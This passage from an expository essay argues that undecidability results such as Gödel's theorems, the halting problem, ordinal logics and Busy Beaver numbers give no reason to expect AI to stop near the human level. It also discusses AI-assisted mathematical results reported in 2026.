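3          loop forever
4      else
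5          return 0
```

Line 2 runs A on the text of the program itself. If A answers "well-behaved", the program goes to line 3 and never stops, so the answer is false. If A gives any other output, the program goes to line 5 and stops. So if A is accurate, the program is well-behaved, but A can't give that answer. "Not well-behaved" would also be false, so A has to abstain. People who trust A can follow these steps and conclude that the program is well-behaved.

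In this simple case, people don't need to trust A. They can run the program and watch it stop, which takes only a few steps more than running A. A can't do the same, because the program can't finish until A does. Any other machine with slightly more time could run the program to the end.

Trust matters more in the general version, where A may use randomness or run forever. The program takes another program P and a record T of a possible run of A on P. It first checks that A could take every step in the record. If the record is valid and ends with the verdict that P is well-behaved, the program runs P on the pair (P, T) and puts "Not" in front of the output. Otherwise it stops immediately.

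If A is accurate, this program always stops, because it only runs programs that A has correctly judged to be well-behaved. But suppose A could judge this program itself to be well-behaved. Someone could then give the program its own text and the record of A reaching that verdict. The program would have to output its own output with "Not" in front, which is impossible, so it would call itself forever and the verdict would be false. People can't check infinitely many inputs by running the program on each one, so here they do rely on the assumption that A is accurate.

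The advantage looks even larger in the version with a time limit. Fix a number of steps *T* and consider this program, which I have simplified from theirs:

```
1  ask A whether this program stops within T steps
2  if A answers "no", stop
3  otherwise, loop forever
```

The program can stop only at line 2, which it reaches only if A answers "no". Since A is accurate, a "no" would be true, so the program does not stop within *T* steps whatever A does. But if A answered "no" well before step *T*, the program would stop before step *T* and the answer would be false. A therefore has to abstain unless it runs for nearly *T* steps. If *T* is 10³⁰, running that long would take about 30,000 years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second. The human proof is a few lines long however large *T* is.

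The proof is short because it assumes that A is accurate. A second machine, B, can write the same few lines if it is given the same assumption. A itself may be able to prove that *if* A is accurate, the program does not stop within *T* steps. People and B differ from A only in that they can assume A is accurate and state the conclusion without making it false.

Panigrahy and Sharan consider upgrading A to a new system, A′, that can solve the instance A could not, and they reply that one can write a new program of the same kind for A′. That is correct, but people can solve the new instance only if they trust A′ as well. Each round of the argument lets the human assume that the latest machine can be trusted, but doesn't let the machine assume this about itself.

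The roles can also be reversed. Imagine a program that displays its own text to Alice, a careful mathematician, and prompts her to type whether it will stop. If she types "yes" within an hour, it loops forever, and otherwise it stops. An AI that assumes Alice never types anything false can prove that the program will stop. Alice can't type that answer without making it false, although she may well work it out and tell a colleague. She is at a disadvantage because the program's behavior depends on her answer rather than the AI's, not because she is less intelligent. If Alice's brain works by computation, the theorem applies to her directly. If she were accurate and her colleagues trusted her, she would not be a "human-level reasoner" either.

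Panigrahy and Sharan say that, unlike Lucas and Penrose, they are not trying to separate human reasoning from every AI system. They note that human reasoning is error-prone and has limited resources, and that an AI might achieve accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning together under looser definitions.

### Are people hypercomputers?

One can also assume that brains exceed Turing machines, without trying to derive it from Gödel. In a 2012 critique of the belief that machines will surpass human intelligence and go on to design still better machines, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello suppose that people are something like infinite-time Turing machines. Joel David Hamkins and Andy Lewis described this model in 2000. An infinite-time Turing machine can complete infinitely many steps and then carry on, so it can solve the halting problem. Bringsjord and his co-authors also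 suppose that AI systems are ordinary Turing machines and that the process of creating them is computable. From these assumptions, they conclude that AI can never reach the level of human persons.

They offer no evidence that people are such machines. They argue that the suppositions are consistent, so nobody can be certain that human-level AI is possible. Two replies appeared with their chapter. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who helped popularise the idea of a technological "singularity", answered that pure deduction is not much use outside mathematics, and that people planning for the future have to consider a range of scenarios and watch for signs of each. The writer Michael Anissimov saw no basis for the claim about human brains. He argued that Occam's razor and decades of cognitive science favour treating the brain as a massively parallel Turing machine.

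Anissimov's reply does not make human-level AI certain, so Bringsjord and his co-authors are still right in a narrow sense. But almost nothing about future technology is certain, and an argument for a limit on AI needs the supposition about brains to be true, or at least likely. Human abilities give no sign that it is. An infinite-time Turing machine could settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, by checking all the even numbers. Mathematicians have tried to settle it for more than 250 years without success.

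Conclusive evidence that human brains are exempt would also be hard to find. A person produces only a finite number of answers in a lifetime, and, as the philosopher David Boyer pointed out in 1983, a computer could store them all. Lucas replied that what matters is what a person could do, not what they happen to do. That is fair, but no one can observe what a person could do in unlimited time.

In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue from the limits of mathematical modelling that no Turing machine can emulate the human brain and mind. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport objected that this shows, at most, that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible. He added that AI may not need a perfect model of the brain. A system can also be extremely hard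 to model exactly, as a turbulent river is, without being able to solve undecidable problems such as the halting problem.

### If brains did exceed Turing machines

If brains could do something that no Turing machine can, there would be problems on which every computer falls short of people, at least on some instances. The limit on computers for those problems would be below the human level. This gives no reason to expect the pattern in the ceiling claim, where machines match the best humans, get slightly ahead and then stop improving.

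The exemption also would not limit how far machines could get ahead on everything else. Chess is a finite game, so a program can in principle play it perfectly, and a person with a hypercomputing brain could do no better. The same is true of any task that a computable method can do as well as possible. Penrose would say that the uncomputable ingredient is understanding, and that it matters far beyond a few odd questions in logic. If so, machines should do worse than people wherever understanding is essential, which again puts the ceiling below humans rather than slightly above them.

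Even if human brains are exempt, AI might become exempt too. If brains can do more than Turing machines because of some physical process, engineers could try to build devices that use the same process, and the theorems about Turing machines would not apply to an AI made from those devices. Lucas similarly thought that people might one day build a system so complex that it no longer operated on mechanical principles and could answer its own Gödel question correctly. He would have said that its builders had created a mind, not a machine.

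## Is there a strongest possible reasoner?

The halting theorem shows that reasoning about programs has no highest level. If it had one, and humans had already reached it, machines with the same absolute limits as ours could not pass us. This is the case in noughts and crosses, where anyone who has learned the perfect strategy plays as well as any computer ever will.

### An ordering with no top

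Take the sound reasoners that are programs, and compare them by the halting instances they settle, meaning the programs about which they give an answer. A reasoner R′ is stronger than R if it settles every instance that R settles and at least one more. Some pairs have no order, because each of the two settles something that the other doesn't. Assume also that a reasoner abstains by running on without answering. (One can easily rewrite a program that prints "unknown" so that it does this.)

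For every sound reasoner R there is a stronger one:

1. Let P be Strachey's program with R as its tester. R abstains on P, so P waits for an answer forever.
2. Let R′ be the program that answers "runs forever" if the question is about P, and otherwise does whatever R does.
3. R′ is sound, because its one new answer is true and all its other answers come from R.
4. R′ settles everything that R settles, and P as well.

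No sound program is therefore the strongest. The same construction that extends R to R′ also extends R′ to R″. Each step can add infinitely many instances at once. For example, adding useless lines to P gives endless variants, each of which runs R on its own text and waits forever for an answer, and R′ can recognise all of them by their form. Two sound reasoners may each settle questions that the other can't, but a program that runs both side by side and gives whichever answer comes first settles everything that either of them settles, so it is stronger than both.

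Incompleteness is therefore evidence against a highest level of reasoning. If a program could solve the halting problem, it would be the strongest possible reasoner about halting, and nobody could surpass the people who used it on that subject. Elementary geometry does have a strongest possible reasoner. Tarski's version is complete, so a program that searches for a proof or disproof of each statement will eventually settle every question in it. An argument for a highest level needs a complete subject like this, but the arguments that cite Gödel and Turing use subjects in which every reasoner can be surpassed.

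However, the proof doesn't show that anyone could build a reasoner much stronger than R, have the resources to run it, or want it. The R′ above is easy to build, but it improves on R by only one answer, which has no practical use. The proof also assumes that programs can grow without limit, since each R′ is slightly longer than the R it came from. There are only finitely many sound reasoners of up to a trillion characters, so there is at least one that no other surpasses. A civilisation that could not store longer programs would therefore have a real maximum, but the proof gives no reason to expect it to be near the human level.

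### Climbing through the ordinals

Formal systems behave in the same way. No sound system that contains enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Any sound extension that proves the original system's consistency is therefore stronger, as Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) point out in *Feferman's completeness theorem*. One can start with Peano arithmetic, add the statement that it is consistent, then add the statement that the resulting system is consistent, and so on. After infinitely many steps, one can pool all the axioms into a single system and continue. Ordinals are numbers that count these steps. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω (omega), and the next is ω+1.

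Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, published in 1939, explored how far this can go. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinal logics* (1998), an ordinal logic is a uniform mechanical way of assigning a formal system to each description of an ordinal, and Turing introduced the idea to overcome incompleteness. At each step he added axioms somewhat stronger than consistency, of the form "if the previous system proves A, then A". He then proved that for every program M that never halts, some description of ω+1 leads to a system that proves M never halts, which looks like a way round Gödel's theorem.

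But an ordinal has many descriptions, and which one you choose affects what the system can prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* shows that the same trick works even without ordinals. Consider this odd description of a set of axioms:

> All the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and also "0 = 1" if M ever halts.

If M never halts, these are just the axioms of Peano arithmetic. If we add the statement that the system with this description is consistent, we can immediately prove that M never halts, because otherwise "0 = 1" would be an axiom and the system would be inconsistent. The proof is correct but useless, because nobody can tell that the added statement is true without knowing that M never halts.

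Turing encoded the same information in a description of ω. A program lists the stages 0, 1, 2 and so on for as long as M keeps running. If M ever stops, the program instead lists the stage just after the limit of its own list. The system at the limit would then contain a proof of its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. So if the system at the limit is consistent, M never halts. The system at stage ω+1 has that consistency as an axiom, so it can prove that M never halts. But to know that the list describes ω, one must already know that M never halts. Turing saw this and wrote that the completeness theorem was "of no value". It shows that Fermat's last theorem has a proof of this kind if it is true, but anyone who chose the right description would already be assuming that Fermat's last theorem is true.

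In 1962, Solomon Feferman used stronger axioms than Turing's, of the form "for every number *n*, if the previous system proves A(*n*), then A(*n*)". They make every true statement of arithmetic provable at some stage below the ordinal ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Turing's axioms cannot do this, because everything they prove already follows from the starting system together with truths of the form "program M never halts". Pakhomov and colleagues have since worked out how many steps each level of the arithmetical hierarchy requires. For a truth in the class Π with index 2*n*+1, some description of ω^*n*+1 is enough.

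Feferman's theorem has the same circularity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recognising a correct description from which a statement follows is at least as hard as recognising that the statement is true. Pakhomov and colleagues call the theorem a negative result. Since a suitable description can put any truth below the same fixed ordinal, the number of steps doesn't measure how strong a statement is. It is a better measure if we allow only natural descriptions, which have no answers built into them. Climbing through natural descriptions brings real gains in strength, but it doesn't reach every truth.

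A program can't avoid this by choosing the descriptions itself. If it listed only correct ones, a single sound program could search all the resulting systems for proofs, and another program would be stronger than that one. Feferman showed that every truth of arithmetic becomes provable along some paths through the descriptions. But *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that none of these paths has even a Σ¹₁ definition. The Σ¹₁ class extends far beyond the arithmetical hierarchy, so no program could follow such a path. There is always a higher step, but no mechanical procedure takes all of them. That would favour people over machines only if people could recognise correct descriptions that no program could, and Lucas and Penrose failed to establish that they can.

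### Do the higher steps matter?

The most natural objection is that each step adds only a contrived sentence. P is designed to defeat R, and few mathematicians need to know that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If stronger reasoners gained only the ability to answer questions like these, the endless ordering would hardly matter.

But stronger systems also give shorter proofs of statements that weaker systems can already prove. Gödel announced this in 1936 for a series of systems that begins with Peano arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers. The next system, second-order arithmetic, adds sets of whole numbers, the one after that adds sets of those sets, and so on. Buss (2021) states the theorem in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, some theorem of the weaker system has a proof of some length *n* in the next system but no proof as short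 as *f*(*n*) in the weaker one.

Gödel measured proof length in steps and never published a proof of his theorem. Other logicians proved the version that counts symbols. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof of the version that counts steps.

The effect isn't special to Gödel's series. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971), in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*, showed that practically any new axiom will do. Suppose that a system T contains a moderate amount of arithmetic, and that T does not prove the sentence σ. Then adding σ as an axiom shortens the proofs of some theorems of T by more than any computable function chosen in advance. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, checked this theorem with the proof assistant Lean. The reason it holds is once again undecidability:

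1. Suppose that some computable function *f* did limit the shortening. If T with σ proved a theorem of T in length *n*, then T alone would prove it in length *f*(*n*) or less.
2. Take any sentence θ. With σ as an axiom, "σ or θ" has a proof of a few lines, whatever θ is.
3. The function *f* then gives a limit on how far one has to search for a proof of "σ or θ" in T alone. If no proof turns up by then, there is none.
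4. T proves "σ or θ" exactly when T together with "not σ" proves θ. The search would therefore decide everything that T with "not σ" proves. No program can do that, because T with "not σ" is a consistent system with enough arithmetic to be undecidable.

This argument doesn't fully answer the complaint, because the theorems it supplies, which have the form "σ or θ", are contrived too. Harvey Friedman found a much more natural example about trees, meaning finite diagrams that branch out from a single root. One tree fits inside another if it matches part of the other's branching pattern, where a single branch of the first may stretch across several branches of the second. Friedman's statement is that there is a number *n* such that every sequence of *n* trees whose *k*th tree has at most *k*+10 points contains a tree that fits inside a later one.

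The short proof uses infinite sequences. Joseph Kruskal had proved that in every infinite sequence of trees, some tree fits inside a later one. A sequence is called bad if no tree in it fits inside a later one. If no *n* has the property, there are bad sequences of every finite length. Only finitely many trees are small enough to come first, so at least one of them begins arbitrarily long bad sequences. For the same reason, some second tree can follow it in arbitrarily long bad sequences, then some third tree, and so on forever. This produces an infinite bad sequence, which contradicts Kruskal's theorem. Second-order arithmetic can carry out this argument, including the proof of Kruskal's theorem, in a reasonable amount of space.

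Peano arithmetic can prove Friedman's statement too, because some *n* has the property and checking every sequence of that length would verify it. But the shortest proof has length at least A(1000), where A(0) = 1 and each later value is 2 raised to the power of the one before. A(4) is 65,536, A(5) has 19,729 digits, and nobody could write out the digits of A(6), let alone a proof of length A(1000). So a reasoner that knew only Peano arithmetic would never prove this theorem in practice, while one with stronger axioms could do so in a few pages. The same difference affects some cases of the halting problem. A program that tries *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds one with the property will halt, but only the reasoner with stronger axioms can prove this in a reasonable time.

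The choice of axioms can greatly affect the length of proofs, even in a complete subject, where one reasoner can't settle more than another in the long run. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (2026) compares two sets of axioms for the whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. Both yield the same theorems, but one set has a separate axiom for every prime number, about remainders on division by that prime. For a certain series of statements, the shortest proof of the *i*th statement from this set has length at least 2^(2^(*i*^ε)), for some constant ε above zero. With the other set, proof length grows only as a power of *i*.

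There is no best system for short proofs either. Consider statements of the form "T has no proof of a contradiction with at most *n* symbols", which can each be checked by brute force. Buss reports that the usual systems of arithmetic can prove such statements about themselves in a length roughly proportional to *n*. But according to *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers* (2020), for any system S there is a system T for which the shortest proofs in S grow faster than every computable function.

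A short proof is useful only to a reasoner that can find it. *Rare Speed-up in Automatic Theorem Proving* (2015) describes an experiment in which two automatic provers worked on random theorems of propositional logic, with and without other random valid formulas as extra axioms. The extra axioms lengthened the proofs much more often than they shortened them. An added axiom can't lengthen the shortest proof, but it gives the prover more ways to go wrong. The provers could already derive the extra formulas, so these added no strength. Still, the result suggests that a reasoner with more axioms has an advantage only if it is good at choosing which ones to use.

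### The same axioms with a larger budget

Two reasoners with the same axioms can also differ in how far they can search for proofs. If one searches all the proofs in Peano arithmetic of up to a thousand symbols and the other searches all those of up to a million, the second settles more questions, although both would settle the same ones if they could search forever.

How much extra computing power helps a reasoner depends on how it searches for proofs. If proofs use 50 different symbols and the reasoner tries every string, a billion times as much computing power lets it search proofs only about five symbols longer. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Buss quotes, Gödel asked how much better the best possible method would be. He thought the number of steps might grow only in proportion to *n* or *n*², where *n* is the length of the proof. With *n*², the same increase in computing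 power would allow proofs about 30,000 times as long. Gödel wrote that a machine could then take over all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions except the choice of axioms. Buss argues that searching for proofs is probably much harder than that, but nobody has settled the question, which is part of the broader question of how much computation hard problems require.

Some computable functions also have no fastest program, as Manuel Blum proved in 1967. For any program that computes such a function, another is much faster on all but finitely many inputs.

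### Learning from data

Most of what people and AI systems do is closer to learning from experience than to proving theorems. In the 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, the computer scientist Shane Legg obtained similar results for prediction. In Legg's model, a predictor is a program that reads the first digits of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next one. It learns the sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Ray Solomonoff had described an ideal method that learns every sequence a program can generate, but no program can carry out that method.

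No program can learn all of these sequences by any other method either. For any predictor *p*, we can generate a sequence by running *p* at each step and writing down the opposite of its guess. The program for this sequence is only slightly longer than *p*, and *p* gets every digit wrong. Another predictor can get every digit right by running the same program. We can build a third predictor that follows whichever of the two has made fewer mistakes so far. It learns everything *p* learns and the new sequence too, so for every predictor there is a stronger one.

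Legg also shows that very powerful predictors can't be simple. If the complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, then any predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself be a program of length about *n* or more, and programs only slightly longer than that are enough. Beyond a certain *n*, a given formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor has this power. Legg puts that *n* in the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system, and concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly a matter of experiment. This limits the design of predictors by proof, but it doesn't stop people from finding good ones by trial and error.

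The sequences that require a complex predictor are also impossible to compute in practice. One simple predictor learns every sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to generate for all large enough *n*. After *n* digits, it runs every program of length up to *n* for 2^(*n*+1) steps and copies the guess of the first one that fits the digits so far. It would need around 10⁶⁰ steps to guess the digit after the hundredth. This predictor does very well in Legg's model only because the model allows unlimited time and data. A predictor that made the same guesses in a second would be far more useful, but no stronger by Legg's definition.

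## How close do human mathematicians come to the limits of computation?

Every sound reasoner has a stronger one, but that would matter little if people had already settled nearly everything that computation can settle. Busy Beaver numbers are one way to measure how far people have got. The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced them in 1962 as a simple example of a function that no program can compute.

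### Every machine of a given size

Some Turing machines with *n* states and two symbols, 0 and 1, halt when started on a tape filled with 0s, and the rest run forever. BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes.

A program that computed BB(*n*) for every *n* would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, because an *n*-state machine still running after BB(*n*) steps never stops. That version of the problem is also undecidable, so no such program exists. The same argument applies to any number above BB(*n*), so no computable function stays above BB(*n*) for every *n*.

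People can still find particular values. To establish BB(*n*), they have to show that some *n*-state machine halts after BB(*n*) steps and that every other one either halts by then or never halts. The largest *n* for which they know BB(*n*) is therefore the largest size at which they have worked out whether each machine halts.

That size is currently five. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody proved that this was the maximum until 2024. The figure was still a lower bound in 2012, when Wiedermann used the growth of these numbers to argue against superintelligence.

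*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which an online collaboration produced. There are about 17 trillion five-state machines, but many differ only in the names of their states or in instructions they never reach. Removing these duplicates left 181,385,789 machines, and the proof establishes whether each one halts. General methods settle most of them, for example by detecting that a machine repeats the same pattern forever as it drifts along the tape. A few needed individual proofs. The proof assistant Coq checked the whole argument. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin for people who work on these problems, Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's AI model Claude in July 2026 to translate nearly all of it into Lean, another proof assistant. The translation for the last two machines was finished by 25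 July.

### Six states

Nobody knows BB(6), but it is enormous. A tower of three tens is 10^(10^10), or 1 followed by ten billion zeros. BB(6) is larger than the third tower in a sequence where the first has eight tens and each later tower has as many tens as the value of the one before it. This bound comes from a machine that a contributor known as mxdys found in June 2025. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) points out that writing out such numbers in standard notation is physically impossible. The record in 2010 had only about 36,500 digits.

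According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, mxdys's list of unsettled six-state machines had 608 entries on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. Contributors have run all the open machines for at least ten trillion steps, but BB(6) is so large that this is almost no evidence that they run forever.

One of the open machines, Antihydra, shows why the rest of the list may be very hard. It starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, to get 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It halts if there are ever more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones so far. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so it almost certainly never halts. Contributors call it "probviously" non-halting, but nobody has proved it. The question resembles the Collatz problem, which asks whether you always reach 1 if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd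 number with three times itself plus one. Mathematicians have long struggled to answer questions of this type.

AI systems now do part of this work. Contributors settled 65 six-state machines in August 2026, and BusyBeaverWiki attributes a further rise in September largely to AI solvers.

One AI-assisted result from August concerns a problem harder than halting. Suppose a machine beeps whenever it is in a chosen state. Among the *n*-state machines that beep only finitely often, BBB(*n*) is the latest step at which any of them beeps for the last time. Whether a machine eventually stops beeping is a Σ2 question, like Turing's question about machines that stop printing, so even a device that answered every halting question could not compute BBB(*n*) for all *n*. According to BusyBeaverWiki, a contributor called carrino used Claude to prove that BBB(4) is 32,779,478. Together they settled every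 four-state case, even though the general problem is in Σ2, the class that Wiedermann proposed as the upper bound on human-level intelligence.

### Where the axioms of set theory run out

The standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, are enough for nearly all of ordinary mathematics. If ZFC is consistent, some machines never halt but cannot be proved in ZFC to run forever. One such machine goes through every proof in ZFC and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, this machine never halts, but a proof of that in ZFC would also prove ZFC's consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

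ZFC also can't prove the value of BB(*n*) when *n* is the number of states in that machine. If it could, it would also be able to prove that the machine is still running after BB(*n*) steps and therefore never halts, which would prove ZFC's own consistency.

The first explicit Turing machine whose behavior standard set theory cannot settle had 7,910 states. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, asked whether the smallest would have about 10 states, about a million or even more. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson answered the possible objection that this is "merely a question of constants" by pointing out that the origin of life is also a question of constants. Chemistry allows molecules that copy themselves, but whether life is common may depend on how small such a molecule can be. Constants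 matter in the same way for a ceiling near the human level, because the theorems establish that every system of axioms has a limit, but not where that limit is.

BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the records since then. Andrew Wade had reached 432 states by August 2025. Four more records followed between 11 and 21 October 2026, and the last three involved AI systems in the design or formal check. The smallest known machine now has 215 states. The axiom of choice, the "C" in ZFC, does not affect these results.

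The smallest number of states for which ZFC fails to determine the Busy Beaver number is somewhere from 6 to 215. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that it is at most 20. After the six-state record of 2025, he wrote in the comments on *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should probably "adjust downwards" from wherever he had put it before.

People have settled every five-state machine and all but a few hundred of the six-state ones, so if ZFC could not settle some seven-state machine, they would seem to be very close to a limit of ZFC, though not of computation. Most mathematicians believe that ZFC is consistent, and anyone who accepts this can conclude that the 215-state machine never halts. Set theorists also study stronger axioms that imply ZFC's consistency. With one such axiom added, which says that very large infinite sets called subtle cardinals exist, the smallest machine that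 the system is known to be unable to settle has 493 states.

Counting states also hides how many machines a reasoner has settled. There are about 60,000 trillion six-state machines, some 3,600 times as many as five-state ones, and a single unsettled machine can be enough to keep BB(6) unknown. Perhaps no system that anyone will ever have reason to trust can prove that the six-state machine Antihydra runs forever. In that case no AI will ever know BB(6) either. An AI could then settle vastly more machines than we do and still be tied with us at five states.

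### Almost all programs can be easy

Another measure is the share of all programs that a reasoner settles. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (2006), Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved that the share of *n*-state machines that one simple method settles approaches 100% as *n* grows. They proved this for machines that start at the left end of their tape and whose run breaks off if they move past that end.

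The method is to run the machine until it halts, falls off the tape or returns to a state it has been in before. In the last case the method abstains. It works because most machines fall off very quickly:

1. Fill in a machine's table at random. Each instruction is then equally likely to move the machine left or right.
2. Until the machine returns to an earlier state, every step uses a new instruction, so its moves are like tosses of a fair coin.
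3. A walk that follows coin tosses is certain to pass the left end sooner or later.
4. A machine with *n* states typically makes about √*n* moves before it repeats a state. As *n* grows, the walk therefore has more and more time to fall off.

The share left over shrinks slowly. By a rough calculation, the method still abstains on about 8% of machines with 10,000 states.

The proof depends heavily on the model. It fails if the tape is endless in both directions, because there is then no end to fall off. In some programming languages the conclusion itself is false. Suppose a language ignores everything after an end marker. A program of *k* bits, including the marker, then accounts for 1/2^*k* of all texts of any greater length. For every sound tester, there is some program on which it abstains whatever text follows the marker, because otherwise trying one ending after another would solve the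 halting problem. If that program has *k* bits, the tester abstains on at least 1/2^*k* of the texts of every greater length.

Even in the model where the theorem holds, the share of programs a method settles is a poor measure of intelligence. A method of a few lines scores almost 100% on large machines, leaving almost no room for a higher score, yet it settles only machines that stop or fall off the tape almost immediately. Nearly all the programs that interest mathematicians are in the small remainder.

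### Famous conjectures as machines

Some of these programs correspond to famous conjectures. The easiest to translate into a program is Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It is true exactly when a program that searches these numbers for a counterexample runs forever. A Turing machine with 27 states can do this search.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies a very precise estimate of how many primes there are up to any size. Its usual form can't be tested number by number, but some equivalent forms can, and Jeffrey Lagarias found an especially simple one in 2002. For a whole number *n*, let H be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. The hypothesis is true exactly when, for every *n*, the divisors of *n* add up to at most H + e^H × log H. For *n* = 6, the divisors add up to 12, and the bound is about 12.8.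 A program can check each *n* in turn and halt at the first failure.

In *Three announcements* (2016), Aaronson reported that he, Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear had built a 744-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Anyone with a complete solution to the halting problem could settle the hypothesis by applying it to this machine.

Many conjectures do not have this form, but each still yields an instance of the halting problem. A program can search all possible proofs in ZFC, or in a proof assistant such as Lean, and halt if it finds a proof of the conjecture.

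### The proofs of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof is correct, it also shows that a known 744-state Turing machine never halts, because that machine halts if and only if the hypothesis is false.

He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers had accepted every step. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*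 (2026) reports that this version also passed all its checks.

Alpöge writes that he had prepared for the problem since his student days, saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, and steered the search towards a setting where something similar might work for the primes. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. The argument needed a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude proposed making the chain about √X links long for the primes up to X. Alpöge says he has little mastery of this part of mathematics and still has to learn much of the argument. When he tried having it written out in English, it ran to more than 250,000 pages.

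His guidance seems to have mattered. In August, Claude had worked on the hypothesis with little human input beyond encouragement. It tried 650 ideas that failed, according to Scientific American, and ended with a partial result. The number theorist James Maynard told the magazine that there was "no pathway" from those approaches to the hypothesis itself. The November proof instead adapted a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a related problem. However, the model may have changed between the two attempts, which could explain some of the difference.

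Mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years because the proof was hard to find, not because of undecidability. A mathematician working with an AI could find it. A week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof only around 2035, as Eliezer Yudkowsky noted in a post reprinted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The halting problem is as undecidable as it was before the proof, and ZFC still cannot settle whether some Turing machines with far fewer than 744 states halt. Human mathematicians were therefore not near the limit of what is provable, even on the problem that many of them most wanted to solve.

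This proof alone doesn't show how far an AI can get without an expert, but other results from 2026 needed less guidance. OpenAI published 377 mathematical results in October, most of which came from a single prompt (Quanta, cited in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

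## If all universal computers are equivalent, can any mind be beyond ours?

Some people argue that no machine can be beyond us in any deep sense, because every universal computer can simulate every other, and a person with unlimited time and paper can carry out any program. For example, a mathematician with enough patience could check every line of a proof that an AI has found. On this view, an AI might think faster than we do, but it could not think anything that we can't.

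### Deutsch's universal explainers

The best-known version comes from David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing. He calls people "universal explainers" because he holds that they can understand anything that has an explanation. In 2022 he gave his reasons to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *David Deutsch*. They go roughly like this:

1. A brain can run any program, apart from its limits on speed and memory.
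2. People can add speed and memory. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
3. No special piece of hardware could give another mind thoughts that are closed to us. Such a piece would exchange electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, and an artificial device could compute the same signals.
4. Humans and artificial general intelligence can therefore have the same range of thoughts.

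The third step is a reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks extraterrestrials might understand things as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Joseph Walker, Deutsch said that an AI could be at most an AGI, because it can't exceed the computational abilities of a universal Turing machine.

In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) similarly doubted that future AI systems would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. He argued that all machines above a certain threshold can simulate one another, so we could follow a much faster mind by replaying its history "in extreme slow motion". His example is a person who thinks ten thousand times as fast as we do. Following one day of that person's thinking would take us about 27 years.

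### What universality leaves out

Universality determines which programs a machine can run, given enough time and memory, but not which program it is running. Deutsch remarked to Walker that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer, and the psychologist Steven Pinker answered that you would be ill-advised to play video games on it. With enough added memory and time, that chip could run any AI system, so if universality alone made minds equal, the chip would already be equal to a human mind.

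Deutsch knows this. He told Pinker that a universal machine comes with almost no knowledge built in, and that the real problem is creating the knowledge needed to write the program. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind after intricate changes to its neurons. On his view, the difference between an ape and a physicist is mostly software, and an AI might also have much better software than ours. Deutsch would reply that there is no further step to take, because people can already explain everything that has an explanation. But two minds that could both eventually explain everything may still differ enormously in how much they have explained so far and how quickly they explain more.

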